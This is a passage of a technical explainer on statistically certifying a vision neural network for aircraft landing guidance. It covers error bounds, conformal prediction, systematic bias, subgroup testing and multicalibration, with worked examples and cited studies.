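| Minor | 10% − ε | 15% |
| Major | 5% − ε | 7.5% |

The critical groups are those where the model does worst or has few examples, such as night landings in poor visibility. Misleading guidance counts as major in this example, so the 5% limit applies. Dalla Corte requires a δ of 0.0001 and suggests Hoeffding's inequality, which gives an ε of 2.2 percentage points for 10,000 independent observations. To meet the limit, the measured exceedance rate could then be at most 2.8%.

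The limits for the critical groups include no generalisation term. Dalla Corte argues that these limits serve to find weak spots, and that adding samples to shrink the term would distort the data set. But one group in the thesis's illustration has only 96 samples. With the same δ, even zero exceedances in 96 samples would only show that the rate is below 9.1%, which does not support the 7.5% limit.

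The larger problem is the gap between allowing 5% of outputs to exceed the error limit and the 10⁻⁵ probability per flight hour that regulators allow for a major failure. Dalla Corte chose the percentages as ambitious but achievable, and expects monitors and other safeguards to provide the rest of the protection. The thesis also sketches a conversion to failures per hour. If the network produces an output for each new sample, it makes 18,000 predictions an hour. With 5% of them over the limit, a failure within the hour is practically certain if one exceedance is enough to cause it. If a failure takes eight exceedances in a row, and exceedances are independent, the chance is at most 18,000 × 0.05⁸, or about 7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

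Eight predictions take only 1.6 seconds, and each shares 59 of its 60 input samples with the one before. A network that is wrong once will very probably be wrong again a fifth of a second later, so the second figure is far too optimistic. Dalla Corte recognises that the conversion requires strong assumptions, including independence, and leaves it out of the proposed certification process.

### Conformal prediction

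An exceedance bound starts with an error limit and finds how often errors may exceed it. Conformal prediction works the other way round. Engineers choose an acceptable miss rate, α, and find an interval around each output that contains the true value at least 1 − α of the time. With 10,000 test approaches and an α of 0.001, the simplest version works like this:

1. Sort the sizes of the 10,000 errors from smallest to largest.
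2. Multiply 10,001 by 0.999 and round up, which gives 9,991.
3. Take the 9,991st error in the list as the margin, q.
4. For each new image, report the network's output plus or minus q.

If the centreline network's errors were normal with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, q would be about 1.65 m. The method works for any error distribution, as long as the new approach is drawn in the same way as the test approaches, so that its error is equally likely to fall at any position in the sorted list. Pai cites work that uses the method to derive lower bounds on the reliability of neural networks.

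The shortage of data also limits conformal prediction. For an α of 10⁻⁷, the engineers would need almost ten million test approaches. With fewer, the method's interval would have to cover the whole range of possible offsets. The exceedance bound needs more approaches, 69 million, because it holds with 99.9% confidence for the test set the engineers drew, whereas the coverage stated by conformal prediction is an average over all the test sets they might have drawn.

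The coverage is also an average over inputs. If a tenth of approaches happen at night, intervals that miss the true offset on 0.1% of all approaches could miss it on 1% of night approaches and never during the day. The misses could also all lie on the same side of the runway.

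## Why a bounded average error does not rule out systematic error

Two different networks could have produced the centreline test result. The first has errors that scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, so it places the aircraft too far left about as often as too far right. The second always places the aircraft 0.5 m too far left. Both have a mean squared error of 0.25 m², and the bound of 0.31 m² holds for both. But averaging 100 independent outputs would reduce the first network's typical error to 0.05 m, while the second would still be wrong by 0.5 m.

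The shifted network even has a slightly better guarantee, with an empirical Bernstein bound of 0.29 m², because its squared errors never vary. Adding more metrics helps only if at least one records the sign of the error, because no metric that ignores direction can distinguish the shifted network from one that always misses by 0.5 m on a random side.

### Squared bias plus variance

Let b be the bias, which is the average of the signed error e over the operating distribution. Each error is then the sum of b and a remainder, e − b. Squaring this sum and averaging gives:

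E[e²] = b² + 2b × E[e − b] + E[(e − b)²]

The middle term is zero, because the remainders average zero by definition. The last term is the variance of the error. Therefore:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

The scattered network's 0.25 m² is all variance, and the shifted network's is all squared bias. A variance can't be negative, so an upper bound B on the mean squared error means that the bias b satisfies b² ≤ B, or |b| ≤ √B. For the centreline network, this limits the bias to about 0.56 m in either direction. The limit rules out some faults, such as a constant shift of 1 m, but the mean squared error alone cannot give a tighter limit. A network with a constant shift of 0.55 m would satisfy the bound.

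More test data would barely help, because as the generalisation term shrinks to zero, B approaches 0.25 m² and the limit on the bias approaches 0.5 m. To limit the bias to 0.05 m using this bound, B would have to be 0.0025 m². The network's mean squared error would therefore have to be a hundred times lower, even if its bias were already zero.

The limit is weaker still for a single group of landings. A group that makes up a share p of all landings and has bias b_g contributes at least p × b_g² to the overall mean squared error, so its bias can be as large as √(B ÷ p). For the 10% of landings that happen at night, this is about 1.8 m. For a condition that occurs on 1% of landings, it is 5.6 m, which is more than the largest possible error, so the guarantee does not limit bias in that condition.

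### The argument in the EASA and Daedalean report

Cima and colleagues also warn that the guarantee may not show a zero mean error, which they call a crucial hypothesis for most methods of filtering outputs or combining sensors. They note that the guarantee's "right-hand side will always be strictly positive", and an upper limit above zero can't prove that a quantity is exactly zero.

This is true for squared error, where the left-hand side is the mean squared error and is zero only if the network is essentially perfect. The scattered network has no bias, yet its mean squared error is 0.25 m². No finite test can show that any sensor's mean error is exactly zero, so engineers have to settle for a limit that is small enough. A bound of 0.0001 m² would be strictly positive and would still limit the bias to 1 cm. The main difficulty is that the centreline guarantee can't provide such a limit,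 because its right-hand side also has to cover the scatter.

The right-hand side can be negative for signed error. If a network's mean signed error on the test set were −0.5 m and ε were 0.1 m, the upper limit would be −0.4 m, which would be evidence of a bias. Limits on both sides of zero can show that any bias is small, and the next section explains how to calculate them.

### Three meanings of "unbiased"

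A network can be unbiased in one sense and badly biased in another, so a requirement that says only "unbiased" is incomplete.

| Meaning | Condition | Errors that must average zero |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased overall | E[e] = 0 | Those on all landings together |
| Unbiased for each input | E[e given x] = 0 | Those on landings that produce the same image |
| Unbiased for each true value | E[e given f(x)] = 0 | Those on landings with the same true offset, such as 2 m to the right |

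The average in the middle row is over all the true offsets that could have produced the same image. A dark or blurred image may have several such offsets. If the image fixes the offset exactly, only one error is possible, and the network is unbiased for that image only if its estimate is exactly right. Engineers can't collect many landings with identical pixels, so in practice they check groups of landings that share a visible condition, such as night.

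A network that is unbiased for each input is also unbiased in every condition that the image reveals, and unbiased overall. Being unbiased for each true value also implies being unbiased overall. But an imperfect network can't be unbiased both for each input and for each true value:

1. If it is unbiased for each input, its errors are uncorrelated with its outputs. The true value is the output plus the error, so the variance of the true values equals the variance of the outputs plus the variance of the errors.
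2. If it is unbiased for each true value, its errors are uncorrelated with the true values. The output is the true value minus the error, so the variance of the outputs equals the variance of the true values plus the variance of the errors.
3. Both can hold only if the variance of the errors is zero.

Engineers therefore have to choose which kind of bias to remove. Standard filters assume that a sensor is unbiased for each true value, but training on squared error pushes a network towards being unbiased for each input.

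### Opposite biases that cancel

The centreline network could be unbiased overall and still err in a consistent direction within each kind of landing. The table gives one possible split of its mean squared error, 0.15 m² by day and 1.15 m² at night, into bias and variance.

| Condition | Share of landings | Mean signed error | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 90% | +0.1 m | 0.14 m² | 0.15 m² |
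| Night | 10% | −0.9 m | 0.34 m² | 1.15 m² |
| All | 100% | 0 m | 0.25 m² | 0.25 m² |

The overall mean is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. A test of the overall mean would not detect that the network places the aircraft 0.9 m too far right on average at night. The zero mean also depends on the mix of landings. If the share at night rises to 30%, the overall mean becomes −0.2 m without any change to the network.

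Researchers have found visible features that mislead centreline networks only in some conditions. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) tested an experimental Boeing system that steers along a runway using a camera on the right wing. In more than 4,000 simulated runs in varied daylight and weather, the system met its tracking requirement only 55% of the time. When the researchers reran the failed cases with the true values in place of the network's estimates, the system met the requirement every time, so the network's errors had caused the failures. The system performed erratically on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's own shadow moved across the image, and the fluctuations disappeared when the researchers turned shadows off.

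Fremont and colleagues measured how far the aircraft strayed, not the network's mean signed error, so their results don't give the size of any bias. They do show that a single cause can affect many runs in the same conditions. Retraining on more varied images made performance consistent throughout the day, but the system still failed where two runways crossed.

*Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) describes a network that misidentified a marking at the side of the runway in the morning but not at night. When the researchers covered the marking with a patch the colour of the runway, the aircraft completed its taxiing task. Engineers who looked for bias only in conditions they expected to be difficult, such as darkness, could have missed this error.

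Checks during flight can miss a consistent error too. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a network that locates the four corners of a runway. Software finds the aircraft position that best fits those corners and rejects the result if the fit is poor. In tests, the check clearly separated normal outputs from ones with the far end of the runway 184 m out of place. But it weakens as the corner errors become more correlated. If they are perfectly correlated, the wrong corners can fit a wrong aircraft position perfectly, in which case the software can't detect the fault.

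### Why the best predictor underestimates large offsets

Suppose glare makes an image equally consistent with a true offset of 1 m and one of 2 m. The output with the lowest average squared error is 1.5 m, which gives 0.25 m² in either case. An output of 2 m, for example, averages 0.5 m². The errors of the 1.5 m output average zero over the landings that produce this image, but whenever the true offset is 2 m, the output is 0.5 m too small.

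Small offsets are usually more common than large ones, so an ambiguous image taken far from the centreline is more likely to resemble images taken closer to it. The best predictor therefore tends to underestimate large offsets. For example, if the 1 m offset were three times as common as the 2 m offset, the best output would fall to 1.25 m.

Lee and Chen (2026), in *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference*, derive the size of this effect for linear regression. If the true values have mean μ, the average prediction for cases with true value y is:

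μ + R² × (y − μ)

R² is the share of the variance in the true values that the predictions explain, which equals 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to that variance. The formula is exact when, for example, all the variables are jointly normal. More generally, R² is the slope of the best-fitting straight line when the best predictor's outputs are plotted against the true values.

If true offsets average zero with a standard deviation of 1 m, and the best predictor has a mean squared error of 0.25 m², R² is 0.75. When the aircraft is 2 m to the right of the centreline, the average output is 1.5 m. If offsets are spread evenly from −2.5 m to 2.5 m, their variance is 2.08 m², R² is 0.88, and the average output for the same 2 m deviation is about 1.76 m. In both cases, the network understates the deviation most when the aircraft is furthest from the centreline.

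Engineers can remove this bias, but doing so increases the scatter. Lee and Chen constrain the regression so that the line has a slope of 1 and passes through the origin. For a linear model, this is equivalent to multiplying each prediction's distance from the mean by 1 ÷ R². In the example with R² of 0.75, the average output for a true offset of 2 m would rise from 1.5 m to 2 m, but the mean squared error would rise from 0.25 to 0.33 m². The network would also become biased for individual inputs.

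Real image networks show the same pattern. In *Digital Typhoon Dataset V3*, Kitamoto, Le Louarn and colleagues (2026) trained 47 versions of a network to estimate a typhoon's central pressure from a single satellite image, each time leaving out two consecutive years for testing. Lower pressure means a stronger storm. The networks underestimated the strength of strong typhoons and overestimated that of weak ones. For the strongest typhoons, with pressures below 920 hectopascals (hPa), the average error exceeded 10 hPa, although the overall root-mean-square error in a standard test was 6.6 hPa.

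Fewer than 1% of the images showed storms below 920 hPa, so a shortage of examples may have contributed. When the researchers weighted pressures in training in inverse proportion to their frequency, the bias for strong storms shrank, but the overall root-mean-square error rose to 8.6 hPa and the pattern of errors remained similar. Kitamoto and colleagues point out that this pattern is not necessarily a defect in the model, because a single image may not contain enough information to determine the pressure.

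*Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025) explains that shrinkage caused by noisy inputs depends on how large the noise is compared with the spread of the inputs, and remains even with infinite training data. For a single input, the standard formula for the slope is 1 ÷ (1 + r²), where r is the standard deviation of the noise divided by that of the input. Noise a third as large as the spread gives a slope of 0.9. Random errors in the training labels add scatter but don't cause this bias.

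The problem can also be hard to see in the training data. *A Systematic Bias of Machine Learning Regression Models and Its Correction* (2024) compares several methods on the quarters of cases with the lowest and highest true values. In an experiment with a linear relationship, XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, had average errors of only +0.02 and −0.02 in these quarters on its training data. On test data, the average errors were +0.70 and −0.68, so it overestimated low values and underestimated high ones.

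### What training leaves behind

Training on squared error would make a network unbiased for each input if it found the true minimum. For a given image, the average squared error of an output c is (c − the mean true value)² plus a variance that doesn't depend on c, so the error is smallest when c equals the mean true value for that image. Real training doesn't find the true minimum, for several reasons.

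One cause of systematic error is limited training data. Balduzzi and colleagues found that their runway network's nonzero mean errors on the validation set came mostly from runways that were absent from the training data, so training had not corrected the network's errors on them.

Regularisation, which penalises large weights to reduce overfitting, is a deliberate bias towards small weights. Suppose a model has one weight, w, which multiplies a perfect measurement of the offset, so the correct value of w is 1. If the offsets average zero with a variance of 1 m², and training minimises (1 − w)² + 0.1w², then w = 1 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.91. A true offset of 2 m then gives an output of about 1.82 m. Stopping training early can have a similar effect if w starts near zero and has not yet reached 1.

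Statisticians meet the same difficulty when they use a regularised model to estimate an average, such as the average effect of a medical treatment. Debiased machine learning corrects the estimate using weighted differences between observed and predicted values. *Pragmatic Deeply Debiased ML* (2026) points out that this removes the largest part of the bias, but a smaller part remains when the errors in the model and in the weighting align.

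### Igel and Oehmcke's experiments

Even the simplest bias, a constant shift in every output, can survive training. Most regression networks end by adding a constant to the output. If training found the value of this constant that minimises the mean squared error, the signed errors on the training data would add up to exactly zero. Igel and Oehmcke (2022), in *Remember to correct the bias when using deep learning for regression!*, give three reasons why it usually doesn't:

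- Engineers stop training before the weights settle at a minimum.
- They often keep the version with the best validation score, which need not be at a minimum either.
- Each update uses a small random batch of examples, so the constant keeps fluctuating.

A small shift in the outputs barely affects the score that training minimises. If the centreline network is otherwise unbiased overall, a shift of 0.05 m adds only 0.0025 m² to its mean squared error, or 1% of 0.25 m². But the shift accumulates when outputs are added up, so the signed errors over 10,000 landings would total about 500 m.

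To correct systematic error, Igel and Oehmcke calculate the mean signed error on the training and validation data and add it to every output. They tried this on two tasks, repeating each experiment ten times. In the first task, a small network estimated a gas turbine's hourly carbon monoxide emissions from sensor readings. In the second, a larger network estimated how many of the 10,000 pixels in a satellite image of Denmark showed forest. The last column below shows the error in the total over the whole test set.

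| Task | Model | R² on test data | Error in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbine emissions | Linear regression | 0.57 | 0.49% |
| Turbine emissions | Network | 0.72 | 2.21% |
| Turbine emissions | Corrected network | 0.72 | 0.34% |
| Forest area | Constant equal to the training average | 0.00 | 0.96% |
| Forest area | Network | 0.977 | 0.86% |
| Forest area | Corrected network | 0.977 | 0.34% |

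On the turbine task, the uncorrected network was more accurate than linear regression for individual hours but more than four times worse for the total. Ordinary linear regression has an advantage on the total because its training errors automatically add up to zero. With the correction, the network was better than linear regression on both measures, and its R² did not change to the precision reported.

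In the forest results, the uncorrected network explained almost all the variation between images, yet its total was hardly more accurate than the total from a constant prediction that ignored the images. The constant was probably wrong mainly because the randomly chosen training and test images had slightly different averages. A similar error in the total can therefore come from a small consistent bias or from large errors that happen not to cancel. The improvement after the correction is better evidence of bias than the size of the original error is.

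*Deep Learning Based 3D Point Cloud Regression for Estimating Forest Biomass* (2021) applied the same correction to networks that estimate the mass of trees from laser-scan data. The correction takes little computation and would remove all of the shifted centreline network's error. It would not help the network with opposite biases by day and night, because that network's overall mean error is already zero. It would not undo shrinkage towards the middle either, since it moves every output by the same amount.

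Igel and Oehmcke recommend using all the development data for the correction, because adjusting one number is very unlikely to cause overfitting. But if the network has already overfitted, its training errors may be close to zero even though it is biased on new images, so the calculated correction will be too small. Engineers can avoid this by using only validation data.

*Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (2025) describes a method that corrects predictions during use by adjusting a constant after each one, according to the latest error. Under mild conditions, the average error over a long sequence approaches zero, even if the original predictions are biased. However, the method needs the correct answer after each prediction, which a landing aircraft may not have. The system would also keep changing in service, while the aviation guarantees assume that it is frozen. Opposite biases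 in different conditions could still cancel out in the long-run average.

### Other uses of the word "bias"

The "bias–variance decomposition" in machine learning textbooks also splits squared error into squared bias and variance, but it averages over many hypothetical networks, each trained on a different random data set and given the same image. The bias is the difference between their average output and the truth, and the variance measures how much their outputs differ from one another.

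Suppose half of all possible training sets produce a network that always places the aircraft 0.5 m too far left, and the other half produce one that always places it 0.5 m too far right. In the textbook sense, the bias is zero and the variance is 0.25 m². But the aircraft carries only one of these networks, and in service its error is always 0.5 m in the same direction. A training method with low textbook bias can therefore still produce a network with a large systematic error.

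Cima and colleagues warn against confusing this textbook sense of "bias" with another common use of the word, for weaker performance in part of the operating space. A network can perform worse at night without being biased there in the textbook sense, because its night errors can scatter widely but evenly around zero, which leaves their mean at zero.

For the centreline network, bias is only a distance in metres to the left or right. In public debate, "bias" usually means unfair treatment of groups of people, such as a recruitment model that scores equally qualified men and women differently. A nonzero mean error for one group can be part of such unfairness, but whether a model is fair also depends on how people use its outputs and what they owe to those affected.

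## Testing for systematic error, overall and by operating condition

Engineers can bound the centreline network's overall bias to within a few centimetres, using the 10,000 test images they already have, by applying the guarantee to the signed error instead of the squared error. This bound covers the average over all landings, so they then have to repeat the test for each condition that might have its own bias.

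### Bounding the signed error

The empirical Bernstein inequality, which also appears in the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), gives a limit on one side only. Engineers therefore apply it twice, once to the signed error and once to the same error with its sign reversed, and use half of δ each time:

1. The signed error lies between −5 m and 5 m, so its range R is 10 m.
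2. With δ = 0.001 split in two, the logarithm is ln(4/0.001), or 8.29.
3. If the mean error on the test images is close to zero, the variance is 0.25 m², and the first term is √(2 × 0.25 × 8.29 ÷ 10,000), or 0.020 m.
4. The second term is 7 × 10 × 8.29 ÷ 29,997, or 0.019 m.

The network's overall bias is therefore within about 0.04 m of the test mean, whereas the squared-error bound allowed a bias of up to 0.56 m. Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of about 0.2 m around the test mean. The normal approximation gives 0.016 m, but it doesn't account for large errors too rare to appear in the sample.

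This limit also keeps falling with more data. A million images would bring it down to about 2 mm if the variance stayed the same, but no amount of data would bring it to zero.

### Why "no significant bias" is weak evidence

Engineers usually check for bias with a significance test. They assume that the bias is zero, and reject this assumption if a test mean at least as far from zero as the one they observed would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Failing to reject it doesn't show that the network is unbiased, though engineers may be tempted to report that it does.

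That conclusion depends heavily on the amount of data. With 100 images, a network with a true bias of 0.05 m would pass the test about 83% of the time. With 10,000 images, a network with a harmless bias of 0.01 m would fail about half the time. Teams therefore have an incentive to collect as few images as possible.

*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) tests whether models treat groups of people differently. It certifies a model if zero lies inside the confidence intervals for the groups' disparities. An interval based on very few people will nearly always contain zero, so a model can pass because there was too little data. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) instead designs its hypothesis tests so that developers benefit from gathering more data.

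More data also makes it easier for a network with little bias to pass an equivalence test. Engineers first set a tolerance, the largest bias the rest of the system can accept. They then assume that the bias exceeds it, and reject that assumption only if the whole confidence interval lies within the tolerance. Suppose the tolerance for the centreline network is 0.05 m. With 10,000 images, the network passes if its mean test error is within about 0.01 m of zero, and an unbiased network has roughly a 96% chance of passing. With 1,000 images, the interval would extend about 0.26 m to each side, so no network with this much scatter could pass.

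Engineers must set the tolerance from the system's requirements before anyone sees the test results. Otherwise, they can always choose one that the network meets.

The intervals that Balduzzi and colleagues calculated for their runway network show that the two kinds of test can disagree. The errors below are in units of the network's own uncertainty estimate, and the tolerance of 0.15 is invented for illustration.

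| Quantity | Interval for the mean error | Excludes zero? | Within ±0.15? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishing point, horizontal | 0.255 to 0.313 | Yes | No |
| Vanishing point, vertical | 0.059 to 0.117 | Yes | Yes |
| Inclination | 0.044 to 0.102 | Yes | Yes |
| Left-right angle | −0.005 to 0.053 | No | Yes |
| Bisector angle | −0.030 to 0.028 | No | Yes |
| Runway threshold | −0.139 to −0.082 | Yes | Yes |

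Four of the six quantities have a detectable bias, but only one bias is too large for this tolerance. The team imagined a test set of a million images and assumed normally distributed errors. They also left out one runway because its errors were clearly biased, so the intervals would apply in service only if the system never landed there.

### Testing one condition at a time

Suppose worn markings shift the centreline network's output by 0.5 m on 1% of approaches. This moves the overall mean error by only 0.005 m, an eighth of the margin calculated above, and adds 0.0025 m² to the mean squared error. Neither change would be noticeable in a test that pools all landings.

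About 100 of the 10,000 test images have worn markings. Under the normal approximation, we can estimate the bias in that condition to within about 0.16 m, which is enough to detect a shift of 0.5 m but not to show that the bias is below 0.05 m. The empirical Bernstein inequality gives a margin of more than 2 m for 100 images, because such a small sample provides little information about rare large errors. Reducing that margin to 0.16 m would take about 1,750 images with worn markings.

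Showing that the bias is below 0.05 m takes about as many images for a rare condition, such as worn runway markings, as for all landings. At the natural rate, collecting 1,750 images of worn markings would take 175,000 approaches, so engineers should seek out runways that have them. They don't need to reweight these extra images, because the bound concerns that condition alone.

Cima and colleagues also recommend studying mean errors over parts of the operating space. Balduzzi and colleagues did this informally, plotting their network's errors on five sets of images and judging the bias from the plots without setting a tolerance. They saw no noticeable bias on the training or synthetic images. They found a slight bias in two vertical positions on a random sample of validation images, and slightly larger systematic errors on images from Buochs, a Swiss airfield. The unfamiliar runways again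 stood out, with median errors off zero and wider scatter.

### Testing many conditions at once

Splitting the centreline network's landings by time of day, wet or dry surface, and runway gives 2 × 2 × 40 = 160 groups. If engineers tested each group at the 5% significance level, they would expect about eight false alarms even from an unbiased network. They can prevent this by giving each group 1/160 of δ, which makes the intervals about 37% wider under the normal approximation. The shortage of images is a much bigger problem, because only about 200 of the 10,000 images show wet runways at night, or about five per runway.

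Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, calculate margins for many groups together. Their method works for any metric that is an average, so it could use the signed error. It relies on the bootstrap, which imitates fresh test sets by resampling the existing one:

1. Draw a new set of the same size from the test examples, allowing repeats.
2. Calculate how far each group's mean has moved from its value in the original set.
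3. Scale these movements to allow for group size, and record the largest.
4. Repeat many times, and set the margin from the value that only 5% of the recorded maxima exceed.

Overlapping groups share examples, so their means tend to move together. The bootstrap accounts for this, but dividing δ among the groups does not. The scaling in the third step is essential, because in a simpler version without it, the margins were useless for all but the largest groups.

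In one demonstration, Cherian and Candès checked prediction intervals that were meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. The input ran from 0 to 5, and they tested 1,275 overlapping ranges of it. With 95% confidence, the intervals contained the true value at least 80.2% of the time in every range of length 1. Because the bounds hold for all the ranges at once, an auditor can choose which range to report after seeing the results.

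Certifying groups in this way is stricter than flagging suspicious ones. For flagging, Cherian and Candès limit the expected share of flags that are false. They tested this on COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, using data on 6,781 people in 58 overlapping groups. They flagged groups whose false positive rate appeared to be more than five percentage points above average, while keeping the expected share of false flags to 10%. They accept this weaker guarantee because a false flag does less harm than a false certificate. This also holds for a landing aid, where a false flag leads only to an unnecessary investigation.

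Both guarantees are exact only in the limit of large samples, so engineers should not rely on the bootstrap alone for a group of 100 images and a δ of 0.001.

### Searching for conditions that are not on the list

If engineers never recorded a condition, such as standing water that reflects the sky, they can't split the data by it, but they can train a second model to predict the network's signed error from the image. If its predictions match the actual errors on fresh images better than chance, the network is biased under some conditions, and engineers can look for those conditions in the images with the largest predicted errors.

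The previous section described a network with a mean error of +0.1 m by day and −0.9 m at night. A second model that learned to recognise night images would predict these two values. Adding its prediction for each image to the network's output would remove both biases and cut the mean squared error from 0.25 to 0.16 m².

Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, turn this idea into a formal requirement. A model is multiaccurate if its average signed error is close to zero in every group of a large collection C:

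|E[c(x) × e]| ≤ α, for every c in C

Here c(x) is 1 if the input belongs to the group and 0 if it doesn't, and α is the tolerance. The algorithm searches for a group where the model breaks the requirement, corrects the model's outputs for that group, and repeats until the search finds nothing. It needs only the model's outputs and a fairly small labelled data set. In experiments, it could improve accuracy for groups such as Black women even without data on race or gender.

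The average in this formula includes a zero for every input outside the group, so the left-hand side equals the group's bias multiplied by its share of all inputs. An α of 0.005 m would therefore allow a bias of 0.5 m in a condition that occurs on 1% of landings. For a safety case, engineers should divide the left-hand side by the group's share and set the tolerance on the bias itself.

A search that finds no group of images with biased errors is also weak evidence that none exists, since a better search might have found one. If a search does find such a group, engineers need fresh images to confirm the bias, because the worst group in any search will look bad partly by chance. They also need fresh images to test the network after correcting it.

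Multicalibration is stricter and requires a predictor to be calibrated within every group. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a calibrated predictor as unbiased "after conditioning on its own predictions". Whenever the centreline network returns 1 m, for example, the true offset should average 1 m. Calibration alone is a weak requirement, because a network that always returns zero is perfectly calibrated if true offsets average zero. Under multicalibration, an output of 1 m must also be right on average at night, on wet runways and so on. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) proves that a predictor can achieve this, to within a chosen error, for any collection of large groups.

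Building a multicalibrated predictor takes a lot of data, however. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that halving the error takes about eight times as many examples if the number of groups can grow as the target gets stricter, and about four times as many if there are no groups or the list of groups is fixed. But the simple method for a fixed list estimates an average for every combination of groups, and even 20 overlapping groups can produce about a million combinations. Lu and colleagues find that if the predictor must also report the variance correctly, halving the error takes about 16 times as many examples. Testing a finished network's mean error in each group on a list is easier than building such a predictor.

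Multicalibration also does not correct the underestimation of large offsets described in the previous section, because a network can be right on average across cases where it gives the same output and still be wrong on average across cases with the same true offset.

### Why no test can settle the bias for a single image

Suppose every error in a test is exactly 0.5 m, about half to the left and half to the right. There are two possible explanations:

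- Every image is ambiguous. The same pixels could come from either of two true offsets 1 m apart, and the network returns the midpoint. Its bias for each image is zero.
- Every image fixes the offset exactly, but the network gets each one wrong, always on the same side for a given image. Its bias for each image is 0.5 m.

No two landings produce identical pixels, so the engineers see each image once and the results look the same in both cases. Without further assumptions, an interval for the bias at one image has to allow for both cases and so must reach 0.5 m on each side, however many images they collect.

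Statisticians have proved general results of this kind. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, studied intervals for the probability of a yes-or-no outcome at a given input. She showed that if inputs never repeat and the method must work for every distribution, the intervals have a minimum width that does not shrink as the sample grows. *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) shows that estimating the median outcome at a given input is as hard as predicting the next outcome there. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) cites similar results for the mean, the case closest to bias.

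Seeking a guarantee for every sufficiently large group, instead of for every input, helps less than one might hope. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, consider prediction intervals that must contain the true value 95% of the time in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. A crude solution is to use intervals that are right 99.5% of the time overall, because even if all the misses fell in a single group of 10%, that group would still have 95% coverage. They prove that no method can do essentially better without assumptions. Engineers can get useful guarantees by restricting which groups they consider, for example to groups of inputs that are close together by some measure.

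The alternative is to make assumptions, for example that similar images have similar errors, which would let engineers average errors over neighbouring images. But *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) points out that the resulting intervals can be trusted only if someone can verify the assumptions behind them. That is difficult for a neural network because, as Cima and colleagues note, changing a single pixel may be enough to turn a wrong output into an adequate one. A certification claim about bias should therefore name the conditions it covers and give a limit for each.

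### Removing a bias or working around it

Cima and colleagues recommend that engineers first try to fix systematic errors by correcting the training or its data. If that fails, engineers should identify the parts of the input space where the errors occur and deal with those parts in another way.

The report links these remedies to two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty can be reduced because it comes from a lack of knowledge, such as too few night images in training. When the input lacks the necessary information, as when glare hides the centreline, the uncertainty is aleatory and cannot be reduced. The boundary between the two depends on what engineers can change. For example, adding a second camera might capture the centreline despite the glare.

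Cima and colleagues assign the first remedy to epistemic uncertainty and the second to aleatory uncertainty. The second assignment is doubtful, because a perfectly trained network would be right on average over all night images, even if missing information scattered its estimates and made it underestimate large offsets. A bias of 0.9 m at night therefore suggests a fault that better training could fix. The report is also inconsistent, because its next subsection treats the uncertainty in regions where the task is "intrinsically harder" as epistemic and describes aleatory errors as isolated.

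Balduzzi and colleagues traced the slight bias on ordinary validation images to the aircraft's roll. The training software had tilted the images at random, whereas real approaches are usually flown with the wings level. The larger errors at Buochs came from that airfield's particular approach pattern. The errors on unfamiliar runways apparently occurred because the network had memorised features of the runways it was trained on, so the team proposed collecting data from more runways, simplifying the network or varying the training images more.

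If retraining doesn't help, engineers can exclude the condition from the operational design domain (ODD), have a monitor withhold the output, or correct the output by the measured bias. All three require the aircraft to recognise the condition. This is easy for night, which it can work out from the time and its position, but hard for worn markings. Cima and colleagues say engineers can then test statistically whether the mean error is zero. An equivalence test on fresh images would be better.

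### Finding the cause by inspection

A bound on the mean error can reveal a bias, but engineers have to look at the images to find its cause. Cima and colleagues describe an aircraft-detection network that mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training images included Robinson R66 helicopters, whose rotors sit on a part shaped much like a cone. The network had apparently learned to associate that shape with helicopters.

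This is a false detection, so it has no signed error in metres, but it is systematic because it recurs whenever the cause is present. The explanation suggests a test in which engineers photograph many cones and other triangular objects and count the false detections. They can then add such images to the training data and repeat the count on new images.

Saliency maps, which show how strongly each part of an image affects the output, can help find such causes. Balduzzi and colleagues made them by blurring one small square of a runway image at a time and measuring how far the estimated aircraft position moved. The network relied mostly on the runway and the horizon, as they had hoped. But on an approach to Buochs, it relied less on the runway's corners and more on the surroundings as the aircraft came closer, which could cause errors at an airfield with different surroundings.

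Such maps can mislead, so Cima and colleagues suggest checking that a map changes when engineers replace the trained network with an untrained one. A map that stays the same probably shows features of the image, such as sharp edges, rather than anything the network learned.

### When engineers want a bias

For some quantities, only one direction of error is dangerous. If software underestimates an aircraft's braking distance, the aircraft may run off the end of the runway, whereas an overestimate only makes the crew more cautious. *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation* (Ducoffe, 2022) describes work at Airbus on a network that replaces a trusted but slow braking model and is meant to overestimate that model's answer almost every time.

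The method adds a constant to every output of the network. Engineers choose the smallest constant that removes every underestimate on a calibration set. The Airbus bound holds for all constants at once, so it still holds for one chosen after seeing the results.

Before the shift, a network trained on squared error underestimated the distance in 55% of cases, with a mean squared error of 5.3. After the shift, the rate of underestimates on the test set was at most 1 in 100,000, and the guaranteed upper bound was 4 in 10,000, with a failure probability δ of one in a billion. The shift increased the mean squared error to between 94 and 142, depending on how the engineers had trained the network. The error was lowest when training took the later shift into account.

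The guarantee used 181,000 calibration examples. If the constant had been fixed in advance, the zero-failure formula would have given a bound of about 1.1 in 10,000, so allowing the constant to be chosen afterwards made the bound about 3.5 times looser. Examples are easy to generate here because the original model can supply the correct answer for any input.

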